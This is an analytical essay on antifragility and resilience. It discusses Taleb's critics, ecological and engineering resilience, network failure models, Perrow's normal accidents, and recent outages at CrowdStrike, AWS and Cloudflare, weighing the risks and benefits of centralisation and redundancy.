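Alexander's doubt is justified for exercise but too strong for options and selection, which have more in common than he allows. Both discard the worse results after they appear. The option holder receives either the profit from buying oil at $10 or nothing, whichever is larger, and the town keeps its better recipes. Taking the larger of two amounts is a convex operation, so a wider spread of outcomes raises the average. Exercise has no such step, because the body repairs and strengthens one set of muscles rather than trying two loads and keeping the better result.

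Practical advice for an antifragile system depends on how the system gains from disorder, so knowing only that it is antifragile is not enough. An options trader needs enough cash to keep paying premiums, a weightlifter needs days of rest, and a population needs newcomers who differ from one another.

Alexander also objects that Taleb's advice makes sense only if people systematically undervalue antifragility. A seller who expected oil to move by 1000 per cent would charge $50 for the option, not $1, and the buyer would again break even on average. Alexander doubts that a whole class of financial instruments could have been mispriced for as long as it has existed. For example, someone who bets on a rise in the VIX, an index of expected volatility in American share prices, gains from unexpected turmoil but loses from unexpected calm, and Taleb does not explain why turmoil should be more likely.

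The objection also applies outside markets. People already exercise partly for their health, and beyond some point, more preparation for an epidemic is not worthwhile. Advice to do more assumes that people currently do too little.

Alexander suggests Taleb could reply that if people underestimate black swans, the world will be more volatile than they expect. Options traders may price volatility correctly because quantifying it is their job, but people choosing a career or preparing for a flood rarely try to quantify it. This is plausible, but it is a claim about human habits and needs evidence from each field. Where that evidence exists, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis may be enough. In Alexander's example, scientists say there is an 80 per cent chance that the coronavirus will not be a big deal. Preparing wastes a little money if the virus turns out to be minor and saves hundreds of thousands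 of lives if it does not, so the case for preparing does not depend on the concept of antifragility.

### Taleb's reply to Shermer

The science writer Michael Shermer raised different objections in *Creative Resilience* (2012), his review of *Antifragile* for *Nature*. He warned of hindsight bias and confirmation bias, since anyone can pick out companies and species that shocks destroyed, such as the video-rental chain Blockbuster or the mammoths, and overlook similar ones that are doing well. He also argued that the 2008 financial crash was predictable, since Taleb himself had predicted it. He found no checklist in the book of what companies or countries could do to prepare for a black swan.

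Taleb replied in a letter to the same journal, *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, that Shermer had mischaracterised the concept. He argued that the relation between curvature and sensitivity to disorder is mathematical and "not derived from empirical data", so measuring fragility requires neither a thing's history nor a forecast of rare events. On the checklist, he wrote that Shermer had overlooked some fifty rules of thumb in the book.

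Taleb is right about the relation itself. It follows from Jensen's inequality, so a list of large systems that thrive can't refute it. The reply also partly answers Alexander's question about what the examples share, because the convex ones all gain from variation for the same mathematical reason.

The claim that a particular company or taxi driver has a convex response is empirical. Shermer's charge of bias was about claims like this, and a theorem about curves cannot show that Taleb chose his examples fairly.

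The mathematics also doesn't account for the option's price. In the oil example, the local test starts from an oil price of $10 and moves it up and down by $100. With a premium of $1, the buyer gains $99 or loses $1, for an average gain of $49. If the oil price stays still, the buyer loses $1, so the Jensen gap J is 50. With a premium of $50, the buyer gains or loses $50, for an average of zero, and loses $50 if the oil price stays still. J is again 50 because the premium appears in every term and cancels out. The test shows that the option holder does better on average when the oil price moves than when it stays still, but it gives the same result for a bargain as for an option that makes no profit on average. Taleb's reply therefore doesn't answer Alexander's objection about price.

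### Holling's two kinds of resilience

In *Antifragile*, Taleb distinguishes antifragility from resilience: "The resilient resists shocks and stays the same; the antifragile gets better" (quoted in Grassi, Mirandola and Perez-Palacin, 2024, *A conceptual and architectural characterization of antifragile systems*). Taleb uses "resilient" here to mean little more than "robust". Ecologists had been using "resilience" in a broader sense for almost forty years.

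Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, contrasted constancy with persistence. An engineer who designs a device for a narrow range of conditions wants its performance to stay constant. In a natural system that keeps meeting unexpected changes, the numbers of each species may fluctuate widely, and the system's persistence matters more than constancy. In one of Holling's examples, a small crater lake in Italy remained in much the same unproductive state for many centuries while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland and then to forest. In about 171 BC the Romans built a road, the Via Cassia, which subtly altered the flow of water, and the whole lake suddenly changed. Its survival of large disturbances over centuries had not shown that it could withstand a subtle one of another kind.

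Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, named two kinds of resilience and gave a measure for each. Engineering resilience is how strongly a system resists disturbance and how quickly it returns to its steady state. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance a system can absorb before it turns into a different kind of system.

People can raise an ecosystem's short-term yield while lowering its resilience. In parts of eastern and southern Africa, wild herds used to graze the dry grasslands in intense bursts with long breaks between them. During the breaks, productive grasses that tolerate drought poorly gained ground, and each burst shifted the advantage back to deep-rooted grasses that withstand it. Cattle ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing, which constantly favored the productive grasses. The land yielded more in the short term,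 but with few deep-rooted grasses left, a drought that the old grassland would have survived could turn the land into scrub.

Holling thus warned about too little variation well before Taleb did, using the term resilience. But the grassland is not a clear case of antifragility, because the bursts of grazing preserve its ability to survive a drought but do not improve the grassland from one decade to the next.

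Holling went further and concluded that reducing variability in a living system "inevitably" reduces the resilience of the part under control. He compared the ranges of internal temperature that different animals can survive: about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded animals on land, 30 for those in water, where temperatures vary less, and 20 for birds and mammals, which regulate their own. A comparison of three broad groups that differ in many other ways cannot show that the loss is inevitable. Holling also points out that birds and mammals flourish despite their narrow range, because a steady body temperature lets them stay active in both hot and cold places. Regulating their temperature made them less resilient to internal changes but allowed them to live in more places.

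A crisis sometimes leads to a new way of managing a system. From the 1950s, authorities in the Canadian province of New Brunswick sprayed forests against the spruce budworm, an insect that strips the trees. The spraying protected the wood supply and encouraged investment in pulp mills, but a moderate, persistent infestation weakened trees over a growing area. In the late 1970s, an inventory showed there would not be enough wood for the existing mills. A new law then restructured licensing and forest management, and local companies began to experiment. Holling calls such an episode an "adaptive lurch of learning". Neither of his measures of resilience covers it, because the management system changed rather than returning to its old state or merely holding together.

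### Bouncing forward and new functions

In *The Concept of Antifragility and its Implications*, the risk analyst Terje Aven (2015) argues that Taleb's concept adds to risk analysis by drawing attention to how risk and performance develop over time. He argues that some variation and risk now may be necessary for high performance later. Checking only whether a system meets its requirements today would miss this.

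Curci and Chiffi (2024), in *Fragility and Antifragility in Cities and Regions*, build on Aven to distinguish antifragility from resilience more sharply. A system is resilient in a restricted sense, or "bounces back", if it restores the functions and output it had before the shock. It is resilient in an extended sense, or "bounces forward", if it restores its old functions and performs better than before. Curci and Chiffi call a system "antifragile" only if it gains by acquiring new functions, which may come from spare parts of its structure. They say this is their own usage, not an interpretation of Taleb.

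Suppose a flood damages a town library, and the staff shelter neighbours in the dry rooms upstairs. The library has bounced back if it reopens exactly as it was, and bounced forward if it reopens with a faster catalogue and higher shelves. If it goes on to run a permanent emergency centre in the upstairs rooms, it has acquired a new function.

Curci and Chiffi's distinction is harder to apply than the library example suggests, because the number of functions depends on how someone describes them. A weightlifter who lifts 100 kilograms for the first time can be described as improving at an old function or acquiring a new one. Their definition also excludes some of Taleb's clearest cases, such as an oil option, which makes its holder money from a volatile market but acquires no new function. A new function isn't always a gain, so Curci and Chiffi also look for positive outcomes. The emergency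 centre, for example, might use up the budget for books.

They also say that a resilient system should still try to reduce its exposure to uncertainty, while an antifragile one would seek more of it, and that resilience may belong to a single component, while antifragility always refers to the whole system. The second claim is hard to reconcile with exercise, since a muscle gains from stress but is only part of the body.

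Other writers on cities relate the terms differently. In *Antifragile Planning*, Blečić and Cecchini (2020) argue that resilience is a limit case of antifragility, presumably the one in which the gain from a shock shrinks to zero. Curci and Chiffi report this view the other way round, with antifragility as a limit case of extended resilience. Because writers use the terms so inconsistently, calling a city "antifragile" conveys little unless the writer says what improved and compared with what earlier time.

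Antifragility may also be the wrong goal. De Bruijn, Größler and Videira (2020), in *Antifragility as a design criterion for modelling dynamic systems*, compared antifragile and robust versions of a simulation model, and the antifragile version gave better results when rare events had large effects. They still concluded that antifragility "should not and cannot always be attained". Putting it into practice means changing decision-makers' policies and eventually how they think. De Bruijn and colleagues recommend judging whether that is feasible before starting.

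### Woods on surprise

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, studies how organisations cope with the unexpected. In *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future*, Woods (2015) sorted the uses of "resilience" into four groups: robustness, rebound, the ability to stretch when surprised, and the ability to keep adapting over the long term. These can conflict. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of power poles. A composite pole is more robust than a wooden one, but it costs more and makes recovery harder once it breaks.

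In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), Woods defines brittleness as a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system past its limits. The opposite is "graceful extensibility", a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when a surprise challenges those limits. A hospital emergency department has it if staff can bring in other resources, reassign roles and set new priorities after a mass-casualty disaster.

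A system loses this ability as it approaches saturation, the point at which current demands take up all its capacity to respond. Woods proposes measuring the risk by comparing the system's remaining capacity with what present and coming events will require. A hospital with every bed full and every nurse busy has no capacity for the next emergency patient, even though it may look efficient.

Adaptive capacity must therefore exist before the surprise that requires it, as Woods (2018) argues in *Resilience is a Verb*. He describes resilience as something a system can do in the future, not a state it has reached. All the definitions of antifragility require a system to gain from disorder, but Woods would count the emergency department as resilient even if it gained nothing from the disaster and the staff just treated the casualties and went back to their normal routine the next morning.

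Woods comes closest to antifragility when he describes how some operators of large websites learn. They tolerate small failures, even at busy times, and study each one soon afterwards without assigning blame. They expect the next failure to be quite different, so they try to improve general skills such as spotting anomalies and coordinating between teams. He also recommends studying surprises that people handled well, which lets an organisation learn without waiting for a catastrophe.

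His evidence consists mostly of case studies of organisations that coped or collapsed. The investigators usually knew the outcome when they looked for its causes, so these studies are open to the hindsight bias that Shermer saw in Taleb's examples. They can show how an emergency department stretched its capacity on a particular night, but are much weaker evidence of how often similar preparations fail elsewhere.

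### A vaccine, a restaurant trade and a patched program

The immune system is one of Taleb's examples of antifragility. A vaccine exposes a person to a weakened or partial form of a pathogen, which may cause a sore arm, a fever or, rarely, a serious reaction. The body then responds faster and more strongly if it meets the real pathogen later. The person is antifragile to the vaccine over a narrow range of doses, and afterwards more robust to the disease. A person vaccinated against measles is not antifragile to measles, since catching it would do them no good. The protection may fade, and it seldom extends to unrelated diseases.

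Vaccination involves little disorder, because doctors choose the dose and the date, and erratic doses would probably work less well. Two of the mechanisms operate at different levels here, since the person overcompensates after a mild stress because the immune cells that happen to recognise the pathogen multiply while others do not. The variety of immune cells existed before the injection, as Woods's account requires. Curci and Chiffi's account requires a new function, and it is debatable whether the person has acquired one. The body now recognises a pathogen it did not recognise before, but recognising pathogens was already a function of the immune system.

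Alexander's teasing list of things that Taleb calls antifragile includes small restaurants. If selection is the mechanism, the restaurant trade is antifragile even though each restaurant is fragile. Frequent closures alone do not prove that the trade benefits. It improves if diners abandon the worst restaurants and newcomers learn from the best, but it may get worse if rising rents drive out good cooks who lack savings. To know which has happened, one would have to compare the restaurants that closed with those that replaced them.

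The lockdowns of 2020 hit every restaurant at once, shutting dining rooms regardless of how good the food was, so failure depended more on cash and luck than on cooking. Some restaurants switched to takeaway within days, using the kitchens, staff and suppliers they already had, which Woods would call stretching. A restaurant that had never sold takeaway, kept the new business afterwards and came out ahead would also meet Curci and Chiffi's test. In that case the restaurant itself changed, which selection among restaurants does not require.

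Whether a program patched after a crash has gained from the crash depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Suppose a hotel's booking program crashes on 29 February because its code assumes that every year has 365 days, and a programmer adds a check to handle that date. The program is now robust to one input that used to break it. This is a small improvement, though the hotel lost a day's bookings and the patch may contain a fault of its own. The program did not repair itself, so only the larger system of program and programmer has learned anything. AI systems that learn from failure raise the same question of boundaries.

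Grassi and colleagues define antifragility in software as the capacity to cope with changes in knowledge, which they distinguish from ordinary fault handling. Their running example is a network whose designers assume that machines running different software share no weaknesses, so an infection can spread only between machines of the same type. If malware crossed from one type to another, the designers could repair the network by cleaning the infected machines, but learning that their assumption was false would also change how they judged every connection in it.

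The hotel's programmers could likewise search for every other place where their code relies on a 365-day year, and check what else it assumes about dates. Grassi and colleagues also list deliberately triggering changes as a way to achieve antifragility. The programmers could have set a test server's clock to 29 February and found the fault on an ordinary working day, without losing any bookings.

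## Centralisation and the size of failures

If ten thousand hotels rented the same booking program from one supplier, a fault in its calendar could stop them all from taking bookings on the same morning. One patch could also repair them all by lunchtime. Taleb thinks the harm from such arrangements usually outweighs the benefit. He argues that large units suffer disproportionate harm, that central control suppresses small failures, and that a mistake at the centre reaches everyone at once.

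### Taleb's three premises

*The Calm Before the Storm* (Taleb and Treverton, 2015) argues that a $30 fall in the price of a barrel of oil does Saudi Arabia much more than twice the harm of a $15 fall. The country's response is therefore concave, but this does not show that size itself does harm, because a small exporter such as Brunei could respond the same way. To show that it does, Taleb needs cases in which a larger unit brings a larger shock on itself.

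*Antifragile* gives the example of the French bank Société Générale, which discovered in January 2008 that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had secretly built up a position of about €50 billion in share futures. The bank sold it within three days and lost €4.9 billion. Taleb argues that ten smaller banks, each with a rogue position a tenth the size and each selling at a different time, would have lost almost nothing, because a small sale barely moves the price. His reasoning about the size of sales is sound, but markets were already falling that week, so size cannot explain the whole loss.

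Taleb's evidence from mergers is weaker. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he notes that merged companies show no gain from their greater size and concludes that something about size harms corporations. But the buyers may instead have paid too much. A poor average return also doesn't show how a large company copes with a shock.

In an essay excerpted in The Dish's *Don't Get Caught In The Middle* (2014), Taleb and Treverton argue that centralisation makes things run more smoothly by reducing deviations from the norm, but concentrates turmoil into fewer and more severe episodes. Scott Alexander's review gives the example of bailouts. A government that rescues every failing company spares its citizens ordinary bankruptcies, until the economy is full of badly run companies and the government has no money left to rescue them. Taleb similarly thinks that the alliances and institutions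 that prevented small wars made a giant one more likely. Two world wars are too few to decide between his view and that of the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that war has declined and treats the two wars as outliers.

Putting out every small forest fire leaves fuel for a larger one later, but enforcing a national building code that prevents kitchen fires does not. Whether Taleb and Treverton's general claim holds therefore depends on what accumulates in each case, and where.

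The easiest argument to accept against centralisation is that a central authority's mistakes affect more people. A corrupt provincial governor can steal one province's funds, while a disastrous national reform harms every province. In China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, the government imposed the same farming policies across the country, and tens of millions of people starved. But good central decisions also benefit the whole country, and a national vaccination campaign depends on central direction. The argument doesn't show whether a central authority makes fewer mistakes.

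### Switzerland, Lebanon and Syria

Taleb's favourite decentralised state is Switzerland, whose cantons run many of their own affairs. He told The Global Observatory that the country has constant volatility and tension, but at the lowest possible level. Alexander adds that people in small communities know one another and bear the results of their own decisions, while large states have to rely on bureaucracy.

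Switzerland is also rich, mountainous and neutral, so its stability may owe little to its cantons. Yugoslavia gave its republics wide powers in 1974 and broke up in wars in the 1990s. Singapore is small and stable but highly centralised. Taleb says most city-states have been peaceful, yet Athens and Sparta fought each other for much of the fifth century BC. He favours local government but accepts that city-states do best under the protection of an empire, and he wants armies to remain centralised.

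Lebanon and Syria make a closer comparison. In the passage of *Antifragile* that Alexander quotes, Taleb writes that a century ago the two had similar wealth per person and the same languages, foods and jokes. The Baath Party took over Syria in the 1960s and, in Taleb's telling, replaced the old bazaars with office buildings. Lebanon had a weak state and a long civil war, but by 2012 it was, by his figures, three to six times as wealthy. Taleb and Treverton add that in 2013 a resident of Lebanon was less likely to die by violence than a resident of Washington, D.C., while the death toll of the Syrian war passed 100,000. They credit Lebanon's small size, its open economy, and power-sharing among its religious groups after the civil war.

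Both accounts explain Syria's collapse after it had begun. The uprising started in March 2011, twenty months before *Antifragile* appeared. The essay lists five sources of fragility in a state: centralised government, an undiversified economy, heavy debt, little political variability and no history of surviving shocks. Syria before the war clearly had only two. It was centralised, and one family had ruled it for forty years. But its economy was spread across farming, industry, trade and tourism, its foreign debt had fallen sharply in 2005, and the regime had survived an uprising in the city of Hama in 1982. Lebanon, the supposedly robust neighbour, owed more than a year's national income.

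The Syrian war killed hundreds of thousands of people. Bashar al-Assad kept power with Russian and Iranian help until December 2024, when a rebel offensive overthrew him in less than two weeks. His sudden fall fits Taleb's picture of a rigid state that looks stable until it collapses.

Lebanon's later history fits his argument less well. Its central bank had held the pound at about 1,500 to the dollar since 1997, while commercial banks attracted dollars with high interest rates and lent many of them to the central bank. In 2019 the flow of new dollars dried up and the banks blocked withdrawals. The government defaulted on its foreign debt in March 2020, and by early 2023 the pound had lost about 98 per cent of its value. In August 2020 a store of ammonium nitrate exploded in Beirut's port, where officials had left it for years. The blast killed more than 200 people and wrecked the country's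 main grain silos.

The currency crisis supports Taleb's warning about suppressed variation. A fixed exchange rate hides small movements, and in Lebanon the losses behind it grew for two decades. But the crisis also counts against his choice of Lebanon as a model of robustness. The country spread political power among many groups but concentrated its monetary risk in one central bank and much of its grain in one port. A stronger state might have moved the ammonium nitrate from the port before it exploded, which is a reason to doubt Taleb's claim to The Global Observatory that "It is always very good to have a weak state."

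Switzerland has a similar mixture, with 26 cantons but, until 2023, only two global banks. The state had to rescue one of them, UBS, in 2008, and over a weekend in March 2023 it arranged for UBS to buy the other, Credit Suisse. The combined bank's balance sheet was about twice the size of the Swiss economy.

### Hubs and random failures

Countries differ in too many ways for comparisons like these to isolate the effect of centralisation. Network researchers can isolate it better by building two networks that differ only in the connections (links) between their parts (nodes), removing nodes from each and measuring what is left.

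In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two kinds of network with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links each. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links. In the other, called "scale-free", most nodes had few links and a handful of hubs had a great many. The researchers removed nodes either at random, to imitate accidents, or in order from the most connected, to imitate an attack, and measured the average number of steps between the remaining nodes.

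In the even network, each loss lengthened the paths a little, whether the nodes were chosen at random or by their number of links. In the network with hubs, removing 5 per cent at random made no difference, because most nodes removed at random have few links. Removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled the average path length, and removing 18 per cent this way broke the network into fragments. The same pattern appeared in a map of 6,209 of the separately run networks that make up the Internet. Removing 2.5 per cent at random had no effect, while removing the 2.5 per cent with the most links more than tripled the average path length.

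Albert and colleagues also report that the even network broke into small fragments after losing 28 per cent of its nodes at random. That figure looks too low. In the standard theory, such a network fragments only when its nodes average one link each. This network started with an average of four, so it should have reached that point only after losing 75 per cent of its nodes. The paper therefore probably exaggerates how vulnerable an even network is to random failures.

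The more centralised network withstood accidents better but was vulnerable to deliberate attack. This weakens a general case against centralisation, because whether hubs make a network more fragile depends on the stressor.

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) argue in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* that the Internet's physical equipment has no such hubs at its core. They examined Abilene, an academic network whose main routers, the machines that direct traffic, stood in eleven American cities. Each had only a few very fast links. Routers with many links sat at the edge, where losing one would cut off only local users. Doyle and colleagues also compared two model networks whose routers had the same numbers of links but were wired differently. The design based on Abilene could carry about 118 times as much traffic as the design built around central hubs, and it performed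 better after heavy damage than the hub design did intact.

Albert and colleagues mapped the connections between whole networks, while Doyle and colleagues mapped the machines inside them, so both could be right about what they measured. But counting links is not enough to tell how a network will fail. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* reached the same conclusion by rewiring three maps of the connections between networks in various ways and attacking each version.

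Doyle and colleagues argue that the Internet's real weakness is to parts that "fail on", meaning that they keep working but send out something harmful, as a computer infected by a worm does. The Internet's rules allow for missing parts, so traffic flows around a dead router, but they do much less to protect it from parts that fail on. The channels that make the Internet adaptable then spread the damage.

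### Cascades between networks

A system without a centre can also fail on a large scale. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations controlled by computers and computers powered by those stations. Each node depends on one randomly chosen partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network.

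Suppose an accident disables some power stations. Their partner computers lose power and fail. Other computers then lose contact with the main computer network and fail too, which disables the power stations that depend on them. Some of the remaining power stations then lose contact with the main grid, and failures keep spreading back and forth between the two networks until they stop or nothing is left.

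For networks with links placed at random, the end state follows from a short equation. Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial accident, a the average number of links per node, and μ the fraction still working at the end. For a single network,

μ = p(1 − e^(−aμ)),

where the bracket is the chance that a node connects to the main cluster. With two interdependent networks, a node and its partner must each connect to their own main clusters, so

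μ = p(1 − e^(−aμ))².

Because of the square, the paired networks either keep a large working core or lose everything. The square of a small number is much smaller than the number itself, so no small positive value of μ solves the equation. In a single network, by contrast, μ can shrink smoothly to zero as p falls.

With four links per node, the paired system keeps 46 per cent of its nodes working after an accident that disables 35 per cent, but none after one that disables 39 per cent. A single network that lost the same 39 per cent would keep 54 per cent working. The paired networks need an average of about 2.46 links per node to survive at all, while a single network needs only 1. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) also describes a gradual breakdown in isolated networks and an abrupt one in interdependent networks.

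Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs lose their advantage when networks depend on each other. A hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node does. For the same average number of links, a network with more hubs also has more weakly connected nodes, which are easily cut off.

Failures spread more easily in the model than in most real systems. The model assumes that every node depends completely on its partner and that nobody repairs anything during the cascade, whereas a hospital or telephone exchange with its own generator would not fail as soon as the grid did. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) therefore treats partial dependence as a separate case. Even so, the model exposes a gap in Taleb's argument, because its two random networks have no centre and can still collapse together when they depend tightly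 on each other.

### Systems tuned to expected shocks

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, studied what happens when a designer knows which shocks to expect. Their model forest is a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each of which either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if that square holds a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the share of squares that still hold trees afterwards, averaged over possible sparks.

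If trees grow at random, the yield rises with the number of trees up to a point, then drops, because a dense forest forms one huge cluster that a single spark can burn. A designer can get a much higher yield by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks. Sparks in the model fall mostly near one corner, so the best design puts many firebreaks there and few elsewhere. Yields rose above 90 per cent, and the average fire was much smaller than in the random forest.

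The drawback is that the few fires that start far from the corner burn large stands of trees, so fire sizes have a fat tail even though spark positions do not. A tree growing in a gap that should be empty lets fire cross it. If sparks begin to land evenly across the grid, large stands burn more often than small ones because they cover more ground.

Carlson and Doyle's model shows how a system can become robust to the shocks its designer expected and fragile to others, though they stress that it has little to do with managing real forests. They got similar results without central planning by adding trees one at a time, always on the square that most improved the yield, which is closer to natural selection than to a master plan. They suggest planting somewhat fewer trees than the maximum, so that the forest can tolerate a misplaced tree or a second spark.

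### Perrow on complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached related conclusions from real accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if separate faults can combine in ways that nobody designed for or can quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part affects others too fast for people to step in.

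His main case was the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, which a course review of the book from Ohio University describes. Two cooling pumps stopped, probably because about a cup of leaked water caused a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the warning lights. A relief valve then opened and stuck. Its indicator showed only that the control system had sent the order to close, so the operators believed it had shut. All four faults occurred within thirteen seconds. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out a third of the reactor's coolant.

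Perrow saw a dilemma in managing such a plant. The people on the spot need freedom to act at once because faults combine unpredictably, but the plant also needs central coordination because each part affects the others so quickly. An organisation that is good at one of these tends to be bad at the other, so decentralising control does not make such a plant safe. Perrow preferred systems built from separate modules, and he thought society should abandon systems that could not be divided this way, such as nuclear plants.

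Perrow (2012) later extended the argument to ownership in *Getting to Catastrophe*, which compares two American textile industries of the nineteenth century. New England had giant mills that owned whole towns and were vulnerable to fires, floods and downturns. Philadelphia had many small family firms, and when one ran out of orders, its workers moved to another nearby. Perrow prefers the Philadelphia model, but he says both industries began a slow decline at the end of the century because of foreign competition and cheaper labour in the American South. The small independent firms handled local shocks well, but they were still vulnerable to pressures that affected them all.

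Perrow also applies his theory more narrowly than many people who cite it. He defines a normal accident as one that happens even though everyone is trying hard to be safe. He blames Chernobyl, Fukushima and the Bhopal chemical disaster on bad management, and says complexity and coupling made them worse.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two risk factors, complexity and tight coupling, but reject his pessimism. They argue that he considered only one safety measure, adding backup components, which makes a system more complex, and that engineers can often loosen the coupling instead. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how controllers hand aircraft from one sector to the next, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for someone to correct a mistake before it causes a collision. A single authority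 can run such a system safely if one controller's error stays within one sector long enough to be corrected.

### Ten firms and their suppliers

A hypothetical example shows when centralisation is worth its risk. Ten firms each need a supplier, and harm equals the square of the number of firms whose supply fails at the same time. One failure causes 1 unit of harm, two at once cause 4, and ten at once cause 100. The square reflects the idea that customers of one failed firm can turn to the other nine, but have no alternative if all ten fail.

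If all ten share one supplier with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the expected harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1. If each has its own supplier, and the ten suppliers fail independently with the same 1 per cent chance, the number of failures N has an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.099. The expected harm is

E[N²] = 0.099 + 0.1² = 0.109.

Sharing a supplier makes the expected harm about nine times as large, although each firm is equally likely to lose its supply either way. The difference arises entirely because harm grows faster than the number of failures. If it were proportional, the expected harm would be 0.1 in both arrangements.

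But a large supplier may afford better engineers and more testing. If these reduce its chance of failure to 0.1 per cent, the expected harm is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, slightly less than the 0.109 for ten separate suppliers. A single supplier therefore has the lower expected harm whenever its chance of failure is below 0.109 per cent.

That conclusion depends on three assumptions. If harm grew with the cube of the number of failures, the shared supplier would need a failure rate below about 0.013 per cent, about 78 times lower than the small suppliers' rate. If the ten small suppliers shared a weakness, their expected harm would be higher than 0.109. The comparison also requires knowing the shared supplier's true failure rate. Ten years without a failure would do little to distinguish a 1 per cent annual failure rate from a 0.1 per cent one, because a supplier with the first rate has a 90 per cent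 chance of such a record and a supplier with the second has a 99 per cent chance.

The average also doesn't show how bad the worst year can be. All ten firms fail together once in a thousand years on average with the reliable shared supplier, and practically never with independent suppliers. If the firms could not recover from a simultaneous failure, a slightly lower average would do little to make up for that risk.

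### CrowdStrike, AWS and Cloudflare

Three recent failures of shared suppliers show what the example leaves out. CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs deep inside its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it released an update that made the Windows version look for a twenty-first item of data where the program supplied only twenty, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had disabled about 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but some belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Many could not start up to receive a corrected file, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Almost all were working again after ten days. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while some of its rivals recovered much sooner.

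Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, two automated programs that maintained its internal address records interfered with each other and left the record for a major database service in northern Virginia blank, so other software could no longer find the database. Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but the system that starts new virtual servers relied on the database and had built up a backlog too large for the system to handle. Full recovery took about fifteen hours. Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and several British banks were among the services affected.

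Cloudflare carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites and shields them from attacks. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that its software used to recognise bots. The file exceeded a limit in the software, which crashed on machines around the world. Engineers first suspected an attack. They got most traffic flowing again after about three hours by restoring an earlier version of the file, and everything was normal within six hours. On 5 December, another faulty change affected about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic for about 25 minutes.

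All three cases support Taleb's point about reach, since in each one a single mistake stopped thousands of organisations within minutes or hours. At CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, the damage came from parts that "failed on", in Doyle and colleagues' sense, because the distribution systems worked perfectly and delivered a harmful file everywhere. The AWS failure was closer to Buldyrev and colleagues' cascade, because one service took down others that depended on it.

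The ten-firm example does not account for how much recovery can differ between outages. Cloudflare's engineers could restore every customer at once by replacing one file, which is an advantage of a shared system. CrowdStrike's customers also failed together, but they had to repair their systems separately. A better model would multiply the number of firms affected by how long each stayed down, which centralisation can lengthen or shorten.

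None of the three outages shows that the customers would have been better off on their own. Ten thousand firms running their own servers would also suffer faults and attacks, mostly too small to make the news. Judging whether centralisation reduces harm would require comparing the total harm with and without it over many years, and outages that everyone notices are a biased sample.

### Four kinds of centralisation

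People arguing about centralisation often confuse four questions: who owns a system, who can change it, where its physical parts are, and whether those parts share a design. A system can be centralised in some of these respects and not in others.

| System | Ownership | Control | Infrastructure | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers running CrowdStrike | Thousands of customers | CrowdStrike released the updates | Spread around the world | One program |
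| Cloudflare's network | One company | One company | Data centres in hundreds of cities | The same software throughout |
| American air traffic control | Mainly one federal agency | Divided among sectors | Many control centres | Common rules |

Cloudflare's data centres would have protected it well against an earthquake in any one city, but they gave no protection against a bad file that went to all of them. CrowdStrike's customers could have looked decentralised because they owned their own machines, but a single company could change all those machines in an hour. Customers who rent the same AI model from one supplier are in a similar position.

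Each kind of concentration needs its own remedy. Splitting Cloudflare into five companies would do little about a software fault if all five ran the same software and received the same updates. Releasing updates in stages limits the damage without a change of ownership, and CrowdStrike extended this practice after its outage. If the faulty file had gone first to 1 per cent of the machines it eventually disabled, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them, and CrowdStrike could then have decided whether to send it to the rest. Staging also delays security updates, which leaves the machines still waiting for them exposed for longer.

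## Redundancy and shared causes of failure

A hotel whose booking program crashes can keep taking reservations if the receptionist also keeps a paper diary. Engineers call this redundancy, which means having more than one way to do a job so that one can fail without stopping the work. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) credits the mathematician John von Neumann with the modern form of the idea. Von Neumann wanted to build a dependable computer from thousands of undependable vacuum tubes. In 1956 he proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them gave.

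### Spares, substitutes and slack

An identical spare takes little extra design work and protects well against random breakage, but it has the same design faults as the original. The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two guidance computers running the same software. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the software produced a number too large for the computers to handle. Both shut down within a fraction of a second of each other, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

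A diverse substitute does the same job in a different way, as the paper diary does. Some aircraft have instruments that measure altitude using air pressure, radar and satellite signals, so conditions that disrupt one may not affect the others. Biologists call this overlap in function between different parts degeneracy. *Networked buffering*, a paper on robustness in complex systems, proposes that identical copies work well in a predictable environment and that degeneracy works better when conditions change unexpectedly.

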